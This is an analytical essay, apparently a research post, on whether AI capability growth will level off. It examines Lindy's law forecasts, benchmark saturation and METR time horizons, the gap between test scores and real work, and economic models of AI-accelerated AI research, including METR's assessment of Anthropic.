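In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (May 2026), Scott Alexander gave the paper first place in a "Sigmoid Misidentification Hall Of Fame". Second place went to the World Energy Outlook, which forecast year after year that growth in solar power would level off. United Nations projections of birth rates came third. The UN kept predicting that steady declines in countries' birth rates were about to slow.

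Alexander argues that a trend need not bend just when a forecaster starts to feel it has gone far enough. This is a fair criticism of the single S-curve, but Alexander unfairly describes the paper as a prediction of the likely path.

A list of wrong predictions that a trend would end also can't show how common such mistakes are, and forecasters miss real slowdowns too. In 1998, Panofsky and Breidenbach still saw exponential growth in accelerator energy, several years after it had slowed. So the list is a good reason to distrust a turning point read off a curve, but it is not evidence that trends usually outlast predictions of their end.

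Alexander thinks the best way to predict when a trend will bend is to understand what produces it. An epidemic is the easy case, because its ceiling is the number of people who can catch the disease. For AI, forecasters know a fair amount about the cost of data centers, much less about how long researchers will keep finding ways around data shortages, and almost nothing about why scaling laws work. For anyone who treats AI as a complete mystery, Alexander recommends Lindy's law, the rule of thumb that a process will probably continue for about as long as it has lasted.

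The rule follows from assuming that we are looking at the trend at a random moment in its life. The fraction of its life that is already over, u, is then equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. A trend that has lasted T years will last T/u years in total. It continues for at least another t years if T/u is greater than T + t, which means that u must be less than T/(T + t). So:

chance of lasting at least t more years = T/(T + t)

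Alexander dates the current era of AI from 2019, which made it seven years old in 2026. The chance that it lasts another two years is 7/9, so the chance that it ends sooner is 22%. The chance that it lasts another seven years is 7/14, or one half, so the median is seven more years. The average is infinite because the formula gives a small chance of extremely long lives.

The rule is less reassuring than Alexander's title suggests. Under the rule, the trend has a one-in-eight chance of ending within a year and an even chance of ending by 2033.

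The answer also depends on when the trend began, which is partly a matter of taste:

| Start of the trend | Age in May 2026 | Chance of ending within two years |
|---|---|---|
| Rise of deep learning, 2012 | 14 years | 12.5% |
| Scaling of language models, 2019 | 7 years | 22% |
| First reasoning models, September 2024 | 1.7 years | 55% |

Which row to use depends on whether progress now rests mainly on reasoning (the last row) or reasoning is just the latest part of a longer trend (one of the others), and Lindy's law can't settle that question.

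A deeper problem is that the rule needs a justified prior, which is an estimate of how long such trends usually last, made before considering this one's age. The formula corresponds to a prior in which lifetimes of 1 to 10 years, 10 to 100 years and 100 to 1,000 years are equally common. If each range is instead a tenth as common as the one before, the chance of ending within two years rises to 1 − (7/9)², or 40%, and the median remaining life falls to about three years. If trends have the same chance of ending every year, a trend's age gives no information about how much longer it will last.

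No one has shown that technology trends follow the first prior, and Alexander acknowledges this, writing of the assumed distribution, "what does this even mean in the case of AI? I don't know". It is also unclear whether we are looking at a random moment. People start asking whether a trend can continue when it has become famous or alarmingly expensive, and both are more likely late in the trend. The 22% is a reasonable starting point for someone who knows nothing else, but anyone who knows something about budgets and chip supply should be willing to revise it substantially.

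### How often do new methods arrive?

Alexander disagrees with Ge and colleagues less than their conclusions suggest. Ge and colleagues say that progress will plateau unless there is another breakthrough on the scale of reasoning, and that curve-fitting can't tell us whether to expect one. Progress in Alexander's airspeed example also depended on new methods. They mainly disagree about how often new methods arrive.

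The two-part model lets us calculate how often new methods need to arrive. Once a method has levelled off, it has multiplied capability by a fixed amount. Suppose each one eventually multiplies the time horizon by 100. Developers would then need a new method about every four years to keep the time horizon doubling every seven months, or every two years to keep it doubling every 3.6 months, the recent pace. Smaller methods would have to come more often. If each multiplied the time horizon by only 10, developers would need one every year to sustain the recent pace.

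Reasoning is the only large new method in Ge and colleagues' model, and one case is too few to estimate precisely how often such methods arrive. If they arrive at random and exactly one arrived in seven years, the 95% confidence interval for the rate runs from one every 15 months to one every 280 years. That range is consistent with both a steady supply of new methods and a single lucky find.

The supply of new methods looks steadier if we divide them more finely. Ge and colleagues point out that instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, also contributed to the early gains, and that base ability could be divided into data, architecture and training methods. But smaller contributions don't necessarily make up for a missing large one. In Gundlach and colleagues' account of algorithmic progress up to 2023, the switch to Transformers contributed far more than all the other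 changes. If that pattern is typical, methods with large effects are rare and their timing is mostly luck.

The rapid growth since 2024 is weaker evidence of a steady supply of new S-curves than it first appears. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, attributes part of the recent speed-up to reinforcement learning having made progress easier, not to companies putting in more research effort. Progress would be easier in the early, steep part of a new S-curve whether or not another curve followed. *Large language models are not improving exponentially* also raises the possibility that longer time horizons partly reflect models running for longer. That kind of growth requires more spending but no new method, and it would end when spending stopped rising.

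Pretraining provides the better evidence for a steady supply of S-curves. The two-part model puts the turning point for base ability in November 2024, which fits the years when OpenAI's loss barely moved. In 2026 the loss began to fall quickly again. Pretraining had seemed to be levelling off, but it recovered within about two years without anything as new as reasoning. Developers may not need a breakthrough each time a curve flattens, because improvements to an old method can make the curve rise again.

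That recovery is also only one case, and part of it may have been a backlog of improvements that OpenAI applied all at once. Still, it is some evidence for a steady supply of new S-curves, since two different sources of progress have produced gains in about two years. Further gains from reasoning would add little evidence, because a single S-curve can rise for a long time before it flattens. A new method that raised capability after gains from both pretraining and reasoning had slowed would be much stronger evidence.

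## Is there a ceiling on capability, or only on the tests?

Fitting curves to past data can't show where AI capability will level off, so another approach is to look for the ceiling directly. "Ceiling" can mean at least four things: the physical limits on computation, the part of the data that no model can predict, the best possible performance on a task, or the maximum score on a test. These limits are at very different levels, and people often mistake evidence of one for evidence of another.

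### Physics and the floor on loss

Today's chips are far from the physical limits on computation. Erasing one bit takes at least kT ln 2 of energy, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At room temperature that is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. An Nvidia B200 performs roughly 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second on about 1,000 watts, or 5 × 10⁻¹³ joules per operation. Each operation erases many bits, but even if it erased a thousand, the chip would be using about 170,000 times the minimum energy.

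Forethought's 2025 work on effective physical limits examines where further gains would become extremely hard, which may happen well before they become impossible. It finds room for gains of many orders of magnitude in software, chip technology and the number of chips.

People usually cite the human brain as evidence that software has room to improve. A common estimate is that the brain performs around 10¹⁵ operations a second, though this could be wrong by a factor of a hundred. Thirty years is about 10⁹ seconds, so a person becomes an expert with roughly 10²⁴ operations. Training a leading model takes up to 100 times as many. A person also hears and reads at most about a billion words in that time, while Microsoft AI's 2026 model was trained on 30 trillion tokens. The comparison somewhat overstates the brain's efficiency, because it leaves out the evolution that shaped it. But we have no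 reason to think evolution produced the most efficient learner possible.

Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, place human intelligence partway along a continuum that ends in an ideal they call Universal AI. Two of these Google DeepMind researchers, Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, had proposed a formal measure of intelligence in 2007:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is an agent, and the sum runs over every computable environment μ. V is the agent's expected reward in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1, and K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that describes the environment, so simple environments count for more. This measure has a maximum, so capability has a ceiling under this definition. But an agent would need unlimited computation to reach it, and nobody can calculate a real model's score or how far it falls below the maximum, because no program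 can compute K in general.

Genewein and colleagues caution that frictions usually turn runaway growth into an S-curve, that nobody yet knows where AI's growth would level off, and that even a superintelligence would not be omnipotent. Airspeed gives another reason for caution, since its records stopped well short of what was physically possible.

The floor on pretraining loss looks much closer. In the corrected Chinchilla formula, E, the loss due to the unpredictable part of text, is 1.82, and Chinchilla's loss was about 1.97. Chinchilla therefore gave the correct next token a typical probability of 14%, and a perfect model would give it 16%. Taken at face value, these figures would mean that language models had almost nothing left to learn in 2022.

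A small drop in average loss can hide a large gain in capability, because the average counts every token equally and some tokens matter far more than others. Suppose that one token in 1,000 is the answer to a hard problem, and that a model raises its probability for that token from 1% to 99%. The model now almost always gets such problems right, where before it almost never did, but its average loss has fallen by only ln(99)/1,000, or less than 0.005. The irreducible loss, E, also limits only how well a model can imitate a given body of text. A model that learns by trial and error can find a chess move or a proof that nobody has written down.

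### Are skilled people already near the limit?

The idea that particular tasks have nearby limits is harder to dismiss. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that chance and missing information often limit performance more than a lack of intelligence does. They predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams with simple software tools, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They accept that computers far surpass people at chess, but think few real-world tasks are like it.

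For forecasting, we can calculate what such a limit looks like. The Brier score is the squared difference between a forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. If an event's true probability is p and the forecaster says q, the expected score is

p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

Even a perfect forecaster has an expected Brier score (squared error) of p(1 − p) on an event with probability p. For an event with a 70% chance, that is 0.21. A forecaster who is off by 10 percentage points expects a score of 0.22, so perfect judgment would improve the score by only 0.01.

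However, p depends on what the forecaster knows. Suppose better information split these 70% events into two equal groups, one with a 90% chance and one with a 50% chance. The best possible score, the average of p(1 − p), would then improve by 0.04 to 0.17, four times the improvement from perfect judgment. Skilled people are therefore near the limit only if they already use nearly all the useful information.

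Weather forecasts have gained about a day of useful range per decade since the 1980s, thanks to satellites, better models and faster computers. Meteorologists think the limit for day-by-day forecasts is about two weeks, because small errors in the starting measurements grow until they swamp the forecast. An expert in 1950 who judged the limit by the best forecasters of the day would have put it far too low. Narayanan and Kapoor may well be right about elections, which offer less hope of improvement because each country holds few of them and some voters decide at the last moment.

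Nobody knows the limit on how persuasive AI could become. That limit depends partly on the listener, who can walk away or ask a friend. Experiments in which people lose nothing by changing their minds are weak evidence about whether AI could talk someone into a serious mistake.

The best human chess players are far from the limit of what is possible. Magnus Carlsen's peak rating of 2882 is the highest of any human, while the best programs are rated around 3,600 on computer rating lists. The gap of about 700 points is approximate because the two sets of ratings come from separate pools of players. Under the Elo formula, a player rated 700 points below an opponent can expect to score just under 2% of the points. Top programs mostly draw with each other from the normal starting position, which suggests that they, unlike Carlsen, are close to perfect play.

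The limits of some mathematical tasks are still unknown. Multiplying two n × n matrices takes at least on the order of n² steps, and the best known method takes about n^2.37. The minimum could be anywhere in between. In 2025, Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve multiplied 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the previous best method, which dated from 1969. Genewein and colleagues also list an AI-found proof that the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can blow up in finite time. No person had proved this, so the best human performance wasn't the limit there.

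Narayanan and Kapoor's two predictions could therefore both come true without AI capability in general reaching a ceiling. A model no better than a good team at forecasting elections could still prove new theorems. Their argument implies a general plateau only if most valuable work is more like forecasting elections than proving theorems. Plenty of work depends on chance and other people's choices, but nobody has measured what share.

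AI could also keep getting faster and cheaper after reaching a limit on quality. Genewein and colleagues estimate that even if investment in chips stopped growing, the computing cost of a fixed AI task would fall at least fourfold a year. At that rate, a job that costs $1 billion today would cost about $15,000 in eight years and just under $1,000 in ten. Air travel similarly became much cheaper after airliners stopped getting faster.

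### How a test makes an S-curve

Any test with a maximum score produces an S-curve if models improve steadily for long enough. The formula behind Epoch AI's mathematics index, P = σ(a(θ − b)), shows why. Here σ(x) is 1/(1 + e^(−x)), θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty and a is how sharply the question separates models. Suppose a is 1 and ability rises by exactly 2 units every year. On two tests, one with difficulty 0 and one with difficulty 4, the scores would be:

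| Year | Ability | Score on the easier test | Score on the harder test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4 | 1.8% | 0.03% |
| 1 | −2 | 11.9% | 0.2% |
| 2 | 0 | 50% | 1.8% |
| 3 | 2 | 88.1% | 11.9% |
| 4 | 4 | 98.2% | 50% |
| 5 | 6 | 99.8% | 88.1% |

Between years 1 and 2, the score on the easier test rises by 38 points. Between years 4 and 5, it rises by less than 2, although ability grows by the same amount in both periods. Someone would conclude that progress had nearly stopped if they saw only this test, or that it had just taken off if they saw only the harder one.

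If ability grows at a steady v units a year, the test score P follows the same logistic curve as a technology approaching its ceiling. The score grows at the proportional rate av(1 − P), where a sets the steepness of the curve and the ceiling, K, is 100%. Whoever wrote the test set that ceiling, so it is not evidence of a limit on the models.

Converting each score to its log-odds, ln(P/(1 − P)), recovers the steady progress, because the log-odds equal a(θ − b) and so rise in a straight line. The conversion works poorly near the top, where a few questions change the log-odds a lot. With n equally hard questions, the standard error of the log-odds is about 1/√(nP(1 − P)). On a 400-question test, that is 0.10 at a score of 50% and 0.36 at 98%. This loss of precision makes a saturated test useless for ranking models.

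Scores on many tests level off below 100%. According to *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026), about 6.5% of the questions in MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge published in 2020, contain errors. A model therefore can't legitimately score much above 93%. GPT-3 scored 43.9%, GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023, and GPT-4.1 reached only 90.2% in 2025.

For its WeirdML index, Epoch AI corrects scores for both lucky guesses and an imperfect maximum:

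corrected score = (raw score − guessing rate)/(maximum − guessing rate)

Rescaling MMLU scores so that the 25% guessing rate becomes 0% and the 93.5% maximum becomes 100% gives GPT-4 a score of 89.6% and GPT-4.1 a score of 95.2%. Each raw point that GPT-4.1 gained over GPT-4 then represents about three times as large an increase in log-odds as each point GPT-4 had gained over GPT-3. We can't tell from MMLU whether progress was speeding up or slowing down by 2025, because a slightly different estimate of how many questions are flawed would change the answer.

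Leading models went from near-zero to high scores on ARC-AGI-3, a test made up of unfamiliar game-like environments, in eight months. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every environment and leading models scored under 1%. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79%. Astra scored 100% on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models.

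On the standard setup, OpenAI's 70.3% is a rise in log-odds of at least 5.5 since March. If the log-odds kept rising at that pace, the score would reach 99.8% after another eight months, a gain of about 30 points compared with almost 70 in the first eight. A chart of the scores would then show a sharp slowdown in 2027 even if the models were improving as fast as before. This is only a rough guide, since ARC-AGI-3 also scores how efficiently a player acts.

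The perfect score is harder to interpret than the 70.3%. Its log-odds are infinite, so it gives only a lower limit on ability. The same model also scored 30 points lower on the standard setup, so the software around the model accounts for part of the result.

### Scales without a maximum

Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI) avoids the cap by linking many tests together. Suppose model A scores 50% on an easy test and 2% on a hard one, while model B scores 98% and 50%. If the slope a is 1 for both tests, B is 3.9 units more able than A, and the hard test is 3.9 units harder than the easy one. A later model, C, that scores 98% on the hard test is another 3.9 units above B. B and C would score almost the same on the easy test (98% and 99.96%), but linking it to the hard test shows that C is 7.8 units above A.

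The chain has no fixed upper limit and can continue as long as people write harder tests and some models get middling scores on each. But it adds no information beyond what the tests provide, so if the best models saturated every test at once, the index could no longer rank them.

METR's time horizon avoids the cap by using tasks of very different lengths. METR hires professionals with about five years' experience on average, times them, and takes the geometric mean of their successful attempts. Each model then gets six attempts at each task. In the notation of Nguyen and Fithian, METR fits the curve

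ln(P/(1 − P)) = α − β log₂(t)

where t is the time a person needs, α reflects the model's ability, and β is how quickly its chances fall as tasks get longer. The log-odds are zero at a success rate of 50%, so the 50% time horizon is 2^(α/β). At 80%, the log-odds are 1.39 and the horizon is 2^((α − 1.39)/β). If β is 0.6, for example, the 80% horizon is about a fifth of the 50% horizon.

A time horizon averages very uneven results. METR gave GPT-5 a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always completed about a third, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

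The human times are also less reliable than they seem. Nguyen and Fithian note that METR had no valid measurement for 29% of the 228 tasks and used an expert's estimate instead. The times also leave out failed human attempts, and ErnestScribbler found that taking these into account raises the models' horizons by 28 to 47%.

The time-horizon scale has no upper limit, but in practice the tests run out of sufficiently long tasks. Lee reports that METR's longest task in April 2026 took people about 30 hours. Once a model solves most of the hardest tasks, they can't set an upper limit on its estimated horizon, so the margin of error grows instead of the scores bunching together. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have moved Claude Opus 4.6's estimate from about 14.5 hours to 8 or 20. METR pays at least $50 an hour, so timing one person on a 160-hour task would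 cost at least $8,000, and few experienced programmers could take a month off to do it.

### The same progress on two scales

Whether AI progress looks linear or exponential depends partly on the units. Three models with both an ECI score and a time horizon show the difference. The horizons are Lee's figures. GPT-5's is higher than METR's first estimate because METR enlarged its task set from 170 to 228 tasks in January 2026.

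| Model | Date | ECI | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 143 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | About 3 hours |

Whether AI progress looks steady or accelerating depends on whether it is measured in ECI points or in minutes of time horizon. The ECI rose almost in a straight line, by 0.8 points a month from GPT-4 to o1 and by 0.9 from o1 to GPT-5. Over the same two periods, the time horizon's monthly growth increased roughly tenfold, from less than 2 minutes to more than 17.

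Both charts are valid. In the logistic formula, we can replace ability θ with u = e^θ and difficulty b with B = e^b. The predicted chance of success becomes u^a/(u^a + B^a), which equals the original prediction for every model and question. But if θ rises in a straight line, u rises exponentially, and test results can't show whether θ or u is the true measure of ability. Epoch AI's unit is also arbitrary, because doubling every ability and difficulty while halving a leaves all the predictions unchanged.

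METR's minutes look more objective because they are based on how long real people take to do the tasks. Nguyen and Fithian tested this by estimating the models' abilities without converting them to human time, then rescaling the results to fit METR's axis. The rescaled scores nearly matched METR's horizons, and were closer to them than their corrected time horizons were. METR's chart may therefore be tracking a general ability score labeled in minutes. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth. But if difficulty for AI rises with task length at a different rate beyond 30 hours, the same gain in ability will produce a different gain in hours.

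This matters for whether exponentially growing compute brings linear or exponential growth in capability, a question Genewein and colleagues leave open. The answer depends partly on the unit chosen. A better-defined question is how much each improvement is worth to the people who use the model, which neither scale measures.

### From tests to work

Most benchmarks use self-contained tasks that a computer can grade, and models do worse on other kinds of work. In METR's November 2026 update, Kinniment and colleagues found a time horizon of about a working week on checkable tasks, but no model designed a test that METR's staff considered useful.

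Models have improved at designing tests. Newsroom America reports that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reached a grade METR calls "borderline above the bar," while models from a year earlier were "clearly below the bar." This is evidence against a ceiling on judgment, but two grades on a coarse scale don't show how fast models are improving. Faisal adds that METR had few judgment tasks and that most of the human times in the new set are estimates. The week-long horizon is therefore less certain than METR's earlier figures.

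In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), Epoch AI tested six recent models on work its own staff do. Its researchers graded the results by hand, and no model met the standard they expect of employees on any task. The models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which is a serious weakness in a system that has to check itself. However, two Claude models matched a contractor at analyzing a data center.

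GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2 roughly tie on the ECI, but on a test of one organization's tasks, Astra averaged 65%, 17 points less than Fable. So a single index can't capture everything that matters at work, even if it has no maximum score. The test covers only that organization's tasks at one time, so it can't show whether the gap is growing or shrinking.

Naam tried to measure the gap in hours, using data that OpenAI and Google published about how their staff use AI. Naam used each model's ECI score to estimate the time horizon METR would have found, then compared that estimate with the model's horizon on real work. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark estimate was 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. According to Faisal, the internal horizons were about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment, and 9 minutes at Google, which would put the benchmark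 estimates at about nine hours and six hours.

OpenAI reports that its models do worse on employees' tasks than on METR's original ones. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) examines where coding agents help its researchers and where their performance remains uneven. Udinmwen (2026) gives some of the figures from it in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*. Agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference systems. Without help, they completed 46% of research tasks that take people two to four hours.

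That 46% makes the 16-minute figure look less bad, because it suggests a 50% horizon of around two hours, about eight times the 80% horizon. Success at OpenAI seems to depend much more on the type of task than on its length, so a single time horizon describes this work poorly. Even at 50%, though, the horizon is only about a twentieth of the working week that METR found for recent models.

One of three objections Naam lists from critics is that the ECI may be the wrong starting point, which is a serious problem for long extrapolations. Each doubling of the time horizon took about 5 ECI points between GPT-4 and o1, but only about 3 between o1 and GPT-5. A model 15 points above GPT-5 would have a horizon about 8 times as long as GPT-5's at the slower rate and about 30 times as long at the faster one. The conversion could therefore be off by a factor of three or four, a large error but much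 smaller than a factor of 33.

Another objection is that Anthropic, whose internal data Naam lacked, may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google. Such a lead can't explain the ratios of 33 and 41, because they compare internal figures for OpenAI's and Google's models with benchmark estimates for the same models. It could explain part of Naam's larger ratio of 133, which compares OpenAI's internal figure with the estimated 80% horizon of the best model from any company on September 1, 2026 (26.7 hours).

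The objection about impossible tasks could matter most. Real assignments are sometimes impossible as given because they rest on a mistake or need access that the agent doesn't have. If 15% of tasks are impossible, a model must succeed at 0.80/0.85, or 94%, of the possible ones to succeed at 80% overall. With a β of 0.6, that shortens the 80% horizon to a fifth of its length. If 19% are impossible, the horizon shrinks about 32-fold, which would account for nearly the whole gap at OpenAI. If 20% are impossible, no task is short enough to meet the standard. As with MMLU's flawed questions, a cap below 100% can make capable models look as if they have stopped improving. But the actual share of impossible tasks is unknown, so these calculations show how sensitive an 80% horizon is to impossible tasks, not that Naam's comparison is wrong.

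The gap is probably also partly due to who does the work. METR's contractors start each task with little background, and METR says its times are likely longer than an expert would need. An OpenAI engineer who knows the code might finish the same task much faster, so OpenAI would count it as a shorter task than METR would.

A constant gap would delay AI's effect on real work without limiting it. A thirty-three-fold gap is about five doublings, or a year and a half at the recent pace of one every 3.6 months. Naam argues that the gap is growing, citing OpenAI's internal horizon, which rose much more slowly than the benchmark trend between June and October. If that continues, AI could level off at real work while its test results keep improving. But this evidence covers only four months at one company. Staff may also have given the agents harder work as they came to trust them, which would hold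 down the measured horizon even as the models improved.

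## Does AI speed up its own research enough to prevent a plateau?

Models now do AI research, so a better model could help build the next one sooner. Researchers call this feedback recursive self-improvement, and it could help prevent a plateau. But research tends to get harder as the easy improvements run out, so the feedback can exist and still be too weak to keep progress going.

### Computers that helped design computers

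Chip engineers have relied on computers for decades because nobody could lay out billions of transistors by hand. Even so, chip progress required more and more people. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb, 2020) estimates that doubling the number of transistors on a chip takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

The same data that skeptics can cite as proof of weak feedback also support a more hopeful reading. Transistors per chip grew by about 35% a year, while research effort grew by about 7%. Ideas did get harder to find, but each 1% of extra effort still came with about 5% more transistors. If every doubling of transistors had also doubled research effort, chip progress would have accelerated sharply.

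Using computers to design chips didn't prevent a plateau, because the software did only part of the job. Computers placed transistors and checked circuits, but people decided what to build, and new factories took years to construct. Better tools also couldn't keep clock speeds rising, because the limit was heat rather than a shortage of design work. Chips are therefore a good precedent for AI research only if its automation is partial.

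Under full automation, AI would do all the research, including choosing the questions. A company could then run as many AI researchers as its chips allowed, and a more efficient algorithm would let it run more of them on the same chips, without waiting for a new factory.

### A model of the feedback

Economists usually describe the race between extra research and rising difficulty with a formula like this:

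growth rate of A = c × A^(−β) × I^λ

Here A is algorithmic efficiency, I is research input, c is a constant, and β measures how quickly improvements get harder to find as A rises. λ measures how much extra research helps. If λ is 0.6, doubling research input speeds up progress by a factor of 2^0.6, or about 1.5. The factor is less than 2 because researchers duplicate some of each other's work.

The ratio λ/β is the returns parameter, r. For growth to stay steady, I^λ has to rise as fast as A^β, so r also equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research input. For chips, r was about 35/7, or 5.

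If people do all the research, I grows only as fast as companies hire. If AI does all of it on a fixed stock of chips, doubling A doubles the number of AI researchers, so I grows in proportion to A. The growth rate of A is then proportional to A^(λ − β), and each doubling of A takes 2^(β − λ) times as long as the one before.

With λ at 0.6 and r at 1.2, β is 0.5 and each doubling takes about 7% less time than the last. With r at 0.7, β is about 0.86 and each doubling takes about 20% longer than the last. The table starts both cases at Epoch AI's best guess for recent algorithmic progress, tenfold a year, so the first doubling takes 3.6 months. The first column of results keeps β at 0.86 but holds research input fixed.

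| Time since automation | Fixed research input | Full automation, r = 0.7 | Full automation, r = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 4.6-fold | 7-fold | 12.5-fold |
| 2 years | 9-fold | 25-fold | 370-fold |
| 4 years | 18-fold | 146-fold | 5 billion-fold |

The last figure mostly shows that the formula must fail at some point. The middle column matters more for a forecast of the next decade. An r of 0.7 is too low for progress to accelerate, but efficiency still rises 146-fold in four years with no new chips. Feedback that is too weak to cause an intelligence explosion can therefore still delay a plateau by years.

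AI does only part of the research today. Suppose research input rises as A^φ, where φ is between 0 and 1, while hiring and spending add to it from outside. Progress then settles at 1/(1 − s) times the pace it would have without the feedback, where s = r × φ is the strength of the feedback. The feedback doubles the pace when s is 0.5, but s must reach 1 for progress to keep going without outside growth.

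### Experiments need compute

The main objection to the model is that researchers, human or AI, need chips to test their ideas. Without spare chips, a million AI researchers could propose many ideas but couldn't test them.

*R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, in which software progress is proportional to labor^0.55 × compute^0.45. If compute is fixed, a hundredfold increase in labor raises progress by a factor of about 13. Fixed compute weakens the feedback considerably, because full automation gives a φ of only 0.55, so r has to exceed 1.8 for progress to accelerate. With r at 1.2, each doubling would take about an eighth longer than the last, instead of 7% less time, as before.

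That formula assumes an elasticity of substitution of 1 between labor and compute. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure the elasticity in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They assembled data on staff, wages and research compute at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. If a company minimizes its costs, its ratio of compute to researchers depends on relative prices:

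compute/researchers = constant × (wage/price of compute)^σ

where σ is the elasticity. Their baseline estimate was about 2.6, which makes compute and labor strong substitutes. It means that when compute becomes ten times cheaper relative to wages, a company uses about 400 times as much of it per researcher.

The second specification counts experiments instead of raw compute, and assumes that a useful experiment has to be close in size to the best current models. The estimated elasticity is then close to zero, so extra researchers would be almost useless without extra compute.

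The two estimates differ because experiments of this kind became more expensive even as compute became cheaper. Between 2014 and 2024, leading models grew much faster than the price of compute fell. In the baseline, companies responded to cheaper compute by buying a lot of it. In the second specification, the price of an experiment rose steeply, and companies hardly changed the number they ran per researcher.

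So the result depends on how large an experiment must be to be informative, and four companies' spending can't settle that. Gundlach and colleagues found that the most valuable improvements up to 2023 showed their full benefit only in large training runs. But Muon, a method for adjusting a model's parameters during training, came from a contest to train a tiny model quickly, and developers have since adopted it widely. Small experiments can clearly produce useful ideas, even if those ideas must later be checked at full size.

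Companies may also have bought more compute for reasons unrelated to its price. Investors gave them far more money over this period, and their researchers became convinced that larger models would work. Either change would raise compute per researcher and make the baseline elasticity look higher than it is.

### How large is r?

Nobody has measured r for AI research well. If research input doubles every year, r is the number of times efficiency doubles in a year. On that assumption, Epoch AI's best guess that efficiency grows tenfold a year gives an r of 3.3, and its 80% interval of 2-fold to 50-fold gives a range of 1 to 5.6. Forethought's estimate of threefold growth gives 1.6.

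These figures are probably too high, because companies increased training compute while they were improving their algorithms. Davidson illustrates the problem with mixture of experts, a design in which only part of a model processes each token. In an invented example, the design makes training 1.1 times as efficient in a run of 10²⁰ operations and 4 times as efficient in a run of 10²⁵. A company that discovers the design at the smaller scale and measures its benefit at the larger one will credit its researchers with the fourfold gain. During an automated research boom, compute would stay roughly fixed, so the company would get a gain much closer to 1.1-fold.

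Davidson thinks the bias is small because companies probably measure their gains every few months, before compute has grown much. In his example of two successive models, correcting for it reduces the gain from 3.3-fold to 2.5-fold.

Even a drop from 3.3-fold to 2.5-fold could decide whether r stays above the threshold. On a logarithmic scale, 2.5-fold is 76% of 3.3-fold, so r would fall by 24%. An estimate of r of 1.2 would become 0.91, below the threshold. An estimate of 3.3 would become 2.5, above the threshold even if experiments need compute in the way Greenblatt's formula assumes. If r instead fell by 88%, the scale-dependent share that Gundlach and colleagues found for 2012 to 2023, the estimate of 3.3 would become 0.4.

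That last cut is too large for comparisons made a year apart, but outsiders can't tell the right size until companies publish how well their newest algorithms perform with the previous year's compute.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best direct evidence of feedback comes from METR's study of one company, Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR kept the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff inside Anthropic for eleven weeks between mid-August and late October 2026. METR's staff interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and studied internal data on test scores, training compute, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use Anthropic's models for free for the work.

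METR concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times the earlier pace, a range based on judgment rather than a statistical calculation.

The public part of the evidence is Anthropic's version of the ECI. Scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Bot Mutiny also reports that other reasonable choices of analysis give ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and that adding models from other developers gives 1.4. METR offers two possible explanations for the 1.4 figure. Anthropic's earlier numbers may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

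METR guesses that AI caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, but thinks that other factors played a larger part when the acceleration began in late 2025. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR is confident faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and that it found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

Outsiders can't check most of this. They can examine the figure of 1.9, but they have to take the 80% on trust. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations and that Anthropic's own researchers were unsure how to read it. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that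 the analysis of bottlenecks is also missing from the public version.

METR's judgment deserves some weight partly because its team, according to Mowshowitz, had not expected a substantial acceleration. Mowshowitz also says that Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Investigators who reach a conclusion far from their own forecasts have probably seen persuasive evidence, although they may have misread it.

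### How much faster would researchers have to be?

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why a doubling of overall progress implies a much larger change in how fast researchers work. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and has not seen the redacted evidence.

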